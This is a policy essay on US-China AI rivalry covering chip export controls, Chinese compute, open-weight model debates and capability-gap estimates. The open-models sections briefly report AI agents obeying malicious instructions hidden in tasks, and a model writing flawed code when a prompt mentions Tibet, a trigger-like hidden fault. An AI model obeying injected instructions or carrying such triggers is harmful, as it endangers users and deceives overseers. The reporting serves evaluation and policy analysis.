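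An operator could stay below the limit at each of several unconnected sites. That would help a Chinese company run a finished model for users, but training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the rule is better suited to slowing training. There is a bigger gap in the United States. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still build data centers there and use them from abroad.

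Nvidia had already started to tighten its own terms. It reportedly told overseas data centers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A data center could still have earned almost half of its revenue from Chinese customers, far more than the new rule permits at any large site.

### Two arguments from one premise

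The case for withholding chips starts with the enormous amount of compute the best AI models need. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are therefore about AI and not really about the chip trade. GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors to train in 2023, and by 2030 the number could be in the millions. China can't make enough good chips, while American companies and their allies can. If Washington withholds those chips, Chinese developers train fewer and smaller models. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule because the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

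The case for selling starts from the same rivalry but assumes that China will eventually have good chips whatever Washington does. Sales that Nvidia loses go to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which spend the money on better products. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, makes this case for investors. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips also find it hard to switch, so a country that depends on those chips today may still do so in ten years. If Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei could later offer other countries both the chips and the software.

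This disagreement depends more on how soon the race will be decided than on how dangerous China is. If AI may bring a decisive advantage within a few years, as Aschenbrenner believes, delaying China by two years matters far more than Huawei's prospects in 2035. If the contest is for long-term sales and influence, as Andreessen's talk of networks and apps suggests, losing the Chinese market could be a serious mistake.

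The argument for an American standard also conflates the chips with the models that run on them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that overseas data centers full of American chips also help Chinese models spread. Nvidia earns money whichever model its customers run, but OpenAI and Anthropic lose business if those customers choose a Chinese one.

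### Who takes which side, and what they sell

Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. At the December 2026 hearing he made the same main argument in a different tone. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. He also said Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which leaves room to sell older ones to China. He accepted that the government sets the policy.

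Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of boosting profits by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also appealed to national security, but to defend the chip sales that Warren condemned.

Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them and competes with Chinese developers, so export controls don't reduce its sales and do weaken its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that building AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips and would probably happen by 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting those chips. A year later he compared selling the H200 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes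 Amodei and Huang as having disagreed all year about both China and open-source models.

OpenAI similarly asked for relief from state laws in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and also proposed keeping China out of the group of countries that could have American AI. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood the Chinese developer DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't discuss because of U.S. export controls. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's computing complied with the rules.

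Palantir and Anduril buy chips, so a ban on selling them to China costs the two companies nothing directly. Andreessen Horowitz invests mostly in companies that rent chips. Chip exports are not the main subject of Sankar's theses, the Little Tech Agenda, or the article by Founders Fund partner Stephens.

David Sacks is the clearest example of a defense-tech investor who favors selling chips to China. As the White House's AI czar in 2025, he defended the decision to allow H20 chip sales to China, arguing that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. He was also warning that American safety rules would help China. An investor's belief in a race with China therefore doesn't predict whether they will support export controls.

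### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated Chinese compute by source, apparently in the spring of 2026. Its median estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

That was about an eighth of the compute the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put American capacity at roughly seven times China's, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and he thinks the gap is still widening. These estimates depend heavily on guesses about rented and smuggled chips, but only a very large error would turn a seven-to-one ratio into near equality.

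The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China would have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, 24 percent of them rented and 22 percent smuggled. Jeong (2026) reports these figures on the South Korean news site iNews24, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and the Financial Times. The November rule can't recover smuggled chips already in China. But if it ended all the rentals and Wang's ratio is right, the American advantage would rise from about seven to one to about nine to one.

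Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money had never been. In November 2026 Zhipu was struggling to finish its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost access to overseas compute. Companies that need investors and customers usually prefer to hide a weakness like this, although a company might blame the rules for its own delays.

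### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Chinese chip makers are much further behind than their chip counts suggest, because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, including output of 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. The projection depends partly on Nvidia's growth, because Nvidia's output of computing power would have to increase about twelvefold in two years for Huawei to fall that far behind while making five times as many chips.

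David Feith, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, cites a lower estimate, also from the Institute for Progress, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of America's. He also says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend chips each year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted China's access to this memory in December 2024 to slow China's AI development and domestic chipmaking, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent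 Rules*. Huawei's output therefore depends a good deal on how soon Chinese companies can make the memory.

It is also hard to say how much of China's chip industry exists because of the controls. Chinese companies now have about twice as much compute from domestic chips as from legal imports, which fits the argument that an export ban funds China's chip factories. But the Chinese government wants self-sufficiency for its own reasons. After the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. If it refuses Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can't make Chinese developers dependent on them by offering to sell more.

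Both arguments may prove partly right under the November rule. It will send more Chinese customers to Huawei, which can't supply them all soon. Chinese developers would then lose time over the next two or three years, while Huawei would gain customers and experience that might matter in ten years.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is the most commonly cited evidence that the controls don't work. In December 2024 it published a technical report on its V3 model, which performed close to the best American models and, according to the report, cost $5.576 million to train. Many people concluded that Chinese engineers could do for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions, and that withholding chips was therefore pointless.

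DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours (2,048 H800s running for about two months) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It says in its report that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. Repeating DeepSeek's work from the beginning would cost far more.

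Amodei made the same point in his January 2025 essay, and added that training one of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. By comparison, DeepSeek's run looks cheap but not extraordinary, since the cost of training a model to a given ability had been falling quickly everywhere. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit just inside the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's success with it is good evidence that the rule was badly drawn but weaker evidence against stricter ones. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party later reported that its 2025 inquiry found DeepSeek had also trained on restricted chips.

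Scarcity does seem to have encouraged good engineering. Kyle Chan (2026) told the same committee that limited access to compute and capital is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models. But American developers can read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods on far more chips, so those methods shrink China's disadvantage only until American developers adopt them.

### Accepting a cost to American companies

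The November rule places a heavy burden on American companies and their customers, requiring chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns the companies they serve. Damac, an Emirati company, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to Jeong. Eleven months earlier, the same administration had attacked state AI laws for burdening American companies.

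Officials can consistently oppose AI safety laws and support chip export controls, because the chip rule is aimed at China. But anyone who makes this defense accepts that a rule can cost an American technology company billions of dollars and still be good for national security. Nvidia's complaint that lost sales weaken the American leader and strengthen its rival closely resembles what Andreessen Horowitz said about SB 1047. Officials who accept this argument against safety laws but reject it against chip controls need estimates of how much each rule slows each side.

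The voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026 can delay an American model by 30 days. Moonshot expects that losing overseas compute would add six months or more to the time between its major models. Even if the added time were only half that, these rough figures suggest that enforcing the chip rule could gain the United States more time against Moonshot than it would lose by reviewing every American model. Anthropic's position makes sense on those terms, since Amodei supports keeping chips from China and also wants safety laws stronger than the ones California and New York have passed, as Parekh reports.

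## Does the threat argue for open models or against them?

A government can stop chips at the border, but it has much less control over who gets the weights of an open model. Since 2023, people who agree that the United States is racing China have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some want American developers to publish their models, and some want them to keep the weights secret. Others want Washington to respond to China's open models by supporting American ones or banning the Chinese ones.

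### Openness as an American strength

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called China probably the scariest danger and also argued that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He didn't explain how this would help keep the Chinese Communist Party from winning, given that Chinese engineers can download the models too.

In March 2024, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, asked Marc Andreessen on X whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla described AI as part of an economic war with China that America had to win. Andreessen replied that if AI were really like the atomic bomb, the laboratories would need wartime security. He said their security was so poor that he assumed the Chinese government was already copying their research every night. Khosla's firm owned part of OpenAI, which kept its models closed. Andreessen's firm also owned some OpenAI shares,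 but it had just led an investment in Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model. He wrote that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because spies could steal a model on a thumb drive, and would mostly hurt startups, universities and allies that can't build their own. This argument depends on weak security. If laboratories could protect their weights, as Aschenbrenner wanted, a closed model would stay out of Chinese hands for at least some time. Zuckerberg also noted that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost the company little.

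A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, published a report that President Biden had requested in his 2023 order on AI. The agency considered the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools, and concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

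### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known example in the case for closing American models came soon after. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institution. The researchers had adapted the model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's license forbade military use, but Meta couldn't withdraw a model that was already on other people's computers.

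The episode is good evidence that a license doesn't bind a foreign army, but weaker evidence that Llama made that army stronger. The researchers had trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is tiny by the field's standards, and nobody outside China could check how well it worked. By then Alibaba had also published its own Qwen models in similar sizes, so researchers without Llama would have had a domestic substitute.

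On November 4, Meta announced that American agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, could use Llama for national security work. Meta had probably been preparing the offer for more than a few days, but the timing let it respond to an embarrassing story with an appeal to patriotism. Its policy chief, Nick Clegg, argued that the United States would benefit if American open models became the world's standard.

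The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to send such weights to a customer in most countries, but it could have posted the same file online for anyone to download. Officials reasoned that open models brought large benefits and weren't yet the most capable.

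### Supporting American open models

By 2025, U.S. officials worried less about what Chinese engineers could learn from Llama. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that January, and Chinese laboratories were becoming the main source of strong open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration argued that open models had geostrategic value because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It proposed making it easier for startups and academics to get compute, but it didn't offer to pay for training a frontier model.

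Private investors put up more money, including the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised that October. A year later the gap remained. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists China's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. In November a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that America still had no open model that could compete on price and performance.

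### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Independent rankings placed it third, second and first on three measures, according to Lawfare, although Moonshot said it trailed the best closed models. It was much cheaper than comparable American models.

Parts of the administration had wanted to act against Chinese models for a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

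- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a license.
- It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

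Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials then left, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner. Kimi K3 gave supporters of a ban a new reason to try.

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, objected at once that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly and wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A month earlier he had warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China. Now he was defending American companies' freedom to use Chinese models. Distrust of regulation explains both positions better than fear of China does.

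An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. If that is true, they have been lobbying for a rule that would remove cheap competitors. But the source didn't name the laboratories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly oppose such a ban.

### What the administration chose

The administration tried to distinguish openness from theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he praised ordinary distillation as part of open innovation and condemned only covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on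 the table" for companies that did such copying.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that developers in both countries use distillation, according to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

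Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that nobody had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. The White House had also left open models out of its voluntary reviews. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after release. It therefore lets the government review closed models, which their developers can still correct or withdraw, but doesn't cover open models, which nobody can recall. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

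### Nvidia's letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia published a case for open models on July 24 with 24 other organizations, including Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir, Meta, Microsoft and Reflection. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let companies control their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. It concedes that nobody can take back published weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks Washington to support compute and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas.

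The signatories appeal to American leadership throughout the letter, although one, Mistral, is French and another, Black Forest Labs, is German. They never mention China, even though Kimi K3 had prompted the letter. The omission was useful because the argument for open models in general also protects the Chinese ones that many American startups use. Nvidia gains from open models wherever they are developed, since customers need chips to run them. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

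Google and OpenAI signed the letter later, which left Anthropic as the best-known company that hadn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had been warning officials about distillation and calling for a national framework for open models. It may have seen no conflict between those positions and signing, since the letter also condemns unlawful copying.

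Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights hardly matter to that threat, because the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help with that, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

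He asks instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favors defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute.

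Most of this would suit Anthropic commercially, but Amodei rejects the measure that would help its sales most directly, a ban on cheap Chinese models in American companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic's argument about China isn't a safety argument, because the company sells its own models for American defense work. That objection is fair for Amodei's first fear, about who holds the power, but not for his second, because a criminal can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

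### Is China a pretext?

Libertarians suspect that the foreign threat is a pretext for control at home. Matthew Petti argues this in Reason in November 2026, under a headline that calls China "an excuse to crack down on AI freedom". He describes a coalition of foreign-policy hawks and AI safety activists who want to stop companies from running open models on their own computers. He compares their effort to the early 1990s, when the American government classified encryption as a military technology and tried to stop people from exporting the software.

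The comparison fits a ban on publishing American weights better than a ban on using Chinese ones, which would restrict imports. Petti also treats mandatory testing as part of the crackdown. A test that a model can pass is a much smaller restriction than a ban, although a small developer might not be able to afford the test.

His suspicion is most plausible where a measure wouldn't reduce the danger its supporters cite. For example, a ban on business use wouldn't stop a Chinese military program, but it would give the closed laboratories more customers. Rules about what federal contractors may run are harder to dismiss, because governments have good reasons to be careful about their own software. Petti also worried that open models had lost their strongest defender when Huang resigned over a personal scandal that month. Huang was back as chief executive by December 3, and Mollman and Feldman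 report that he told senators that day that President Trump had called him twice during his absence.

### How many people use Chinese open models?

No public source counts all use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to tell anyone. The House committees found that Chinese models were already common in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer service, coding and inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

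Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts each model's derivatives, which are models that people have built from it and uploaded. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 in March 2026. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, later counted more than 113,000, which was more than Meta's and Google's models had combined. The count measures developers' interest, but it includes abandoned experiments and leaves out derivatives that companies keep private.

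The other measure is downloads. Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16 percent. Automated systems often download the same model many times, so this small difference means little. The result is also more than a year old.

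OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, measures use in tokens. *State of AI*, its December 2025 study with Andreessen Horowitz, reported that Chinese open models had handled about 13 percent of OpenRouter's traffic over the previous year and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Closed models still handled about 70 percent. More recently, five Chinese models were among the service's most used each week, according to the American Action Forum. Petti puts the share of all open models at about 80 percent, but he relies on a third-party website. Kimi K3 and its rivals may have sharply increased the share since 2025, or the website may count differently.

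OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, often to save money, so they use open models more than most businesses do. OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run models themselves and most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, who buy directly.

In 2025, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80 percent of startups building on open models were using Chinese ones. He put startups that build on open models at 20 to 30 percent of the total, so by his figures 16 to 24 percent of all startups were using Chinese models. People also quote his estimate without the limit to open models, as if 80 percent of all startups used Chinese models.

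### Four risks and what would reduce them

Speakers in this debate often treat several dangers as one. The table shows how four possible policies would affect each.

| Risk | Ban publishing American weights | Ban American use of Chinese models | Test models before release | Subsidize American open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America loses its lead | Helps a little | Barely helps | Doesn't help | Helps only with market share |
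| Anyone can misuse a model | Helps only with American models | Doesn't help | Helps if developers everywhere take part | Could make it worse |
| Foreign models have hidden faults or censorship | Could make it worse | Helps where companies obey | Finds some faults | Helps if users switch |
| America depends on a foreign supplier | Makes it worse | Helps, at an immediate cost | Doesn't help | Helps if the models are good enough |

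Chinese developers have little to gain from American open models while their own are better. They gain more from closed American models, which anyone with an account can query. Fable was closed, and the administration says Moonshot copied it anyway. Stopping distillation therefore does more to protect the American lead than keeping weights secret. According to Zhou, Anthropic added defenses in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Chip controls also help, and sources told The Business Times that the two measures together could hold back Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

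Anyone can misuse an open model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use of such models would not have stopped this attack, and Tom's Hardware points out that it would also be very difficult to enforce against individuals.

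Open models are also becoming more dangerous in absolute terms. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. Then in September an American developer reported that the newest open model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind. But the gap in their own example is five months, and in July Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The gap had hardly changed, but a model five months behind the frontier could now do serious damage.

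Tests before release address this danger most directly, but only if Chinese developers take part. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model to pass safety tests before companies can sell or use it in the United States. This would give Moonshot and Alibaba a commercial reason to make their models safer, but a developer with no interest in American customers could ignore it. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global, and that China might agree to tests for biological weapons risks because a pandemic would threaten China too.

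Censorship is fairly easy to find by asking a model about subjects that the Chinese government restricts. In 2025 tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese claims about four times as often as American models did. The center also found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

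Some faults appear only in particular circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike, which later signed Nvidia's letter, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training. A tester who didn't mention such subjects would have missed it, and someone who wanted to hide a fault could choose a much less obvious trigger.

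A ban would protect the companies that obeyed it, but it could keep the models from researchers who look for such faults. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). The House committees propose narrower limits. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and establish an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

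The committees compare dependence on Chinese models to dependence on Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Open models create a weaker dependence, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it even if the developer or the Chinese government objects. The risk lies in later versions. The committees note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

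A company that lost access to new Chinese models would need a good American alternative, and a ban alone wouldn't create one. The committees therefore recommend an American open-weight initiative. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights, which would cost the government much less. Either policy would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could download a strong American model just as easily as Kimi K3. If the government paid for the model, it could at least require safety tests before anyone published the weights, which it can't require of Moonshot.

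## How close is China, and does it work under fewer rules?

The concession claim depends partly on whether Chinese developers are free of rules like those proposed for American companies, and whether the American lead is large and lasting enough to be worth protecting. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, and the gap has been roughly that size since 2023. Chinese developers are subject to many rules, but these have more to do with politics than with the dangers that American safety bills address.

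### Votes and percentages

Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, helped spread the idea that China had nearly caught up. It reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri uses these figures to argue that technological leads don't last.

The figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Leading models had ratings between about 1,250 and 1,400 in that period. A 9.3 percent lead is about 116 points, so the American model would win about two-thirds of its contests with the Chinese one. A 1.7 percent lead is about 24 points, or 53 percent of contests. The gap did shrink, but the percentages mean little because the predicted share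 of wins depends only on the difference between two ratings. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same and both percentages would fall by more than 40 percent.

Votes also measure what visitors can notice. Two good models may give equally pleasant answers to an everyday question even if one is much better at a task that takes a programmer all day.

Later percentages are no easier to interpret. Stanford's 2026 edition declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), although the best American model led by 2.7 percent that March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily,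 gave a record low of about 3 percent. A gap of 2.7 percent in March can't have reached a record low of 6 percent in June, so these figures can't all measure the same thing.

### Counting in months

The gap is easier to understand in months, meaning how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model can do now. Epoch AI calculates it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

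The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

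In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On three high-school mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so those tests were too easy to show a gap. DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 32 percent to 71 on a set of hard hacking problems. Developers can train a model for well-known public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions turn up in its training data, but they can't easily do that with private ones.

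CAISI's overall scores mean that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where the Chinese model has an even chance. The center may have an incentive to find a large gap, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the results and published the score on each one. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reported a smaller gap. The model, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

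### What Kimi K3 changed

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people concluded that America's AI lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a vote on web-page coding. Moonshot published results for 35 tests, and its model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that 24 of those 35 tests measured vision or the ability to act as an agent. None covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious mathematics test. The analyst then measured the gap on two broad indexes. Kimi K3 was one to three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index,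 based on a preliminary score the analyst calculated.

The hacking tests showed a much larger difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the other, a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

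The table lists the main estimates.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests | 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on a similar set of tests | 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 3 months |
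| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | Internal estimate | 3 to 6 months |

All of these comparisons use published models, which may understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, six weeks before the company announced it in April. American companies also test models longer before release than Chinese companies do, which the analyst thinks could add about a month to the real gap. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

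### Where "six to nine months" comes from

David Sacks used this figure in June when he warned against overregulation, and Dan Wang repeated it in Freedom Frequency in November without giving a source. It was already in circulation. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, called it "debated" in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute calling a similar lag of six to eight months "conventional wisdom". According to Axios, policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

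Sacks's figure of six to nine months doesn't seem to come from any single study. The closest measurements are Epoch AI's average of seven months and the eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI published about five weeks before he spoke. His figure was a fair summary of the evidence up to that spring.

Wang's figure describes the second half of the year less well. After Kimi K3, Lambert thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, and DeepSeek's own researchers said three to six. American companies have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the figure may have become accurate again by November, but Wang doesn't cite any measurement showing this.

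A shorter lag in months also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lag equals about eight points. In 2026, the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones, but Epoch AI puts that gap at eight points too. If these figures are comparable, the American companies were improving faster, and the Chinese companies were about as far behind in ability as before, despite the shorter lag.

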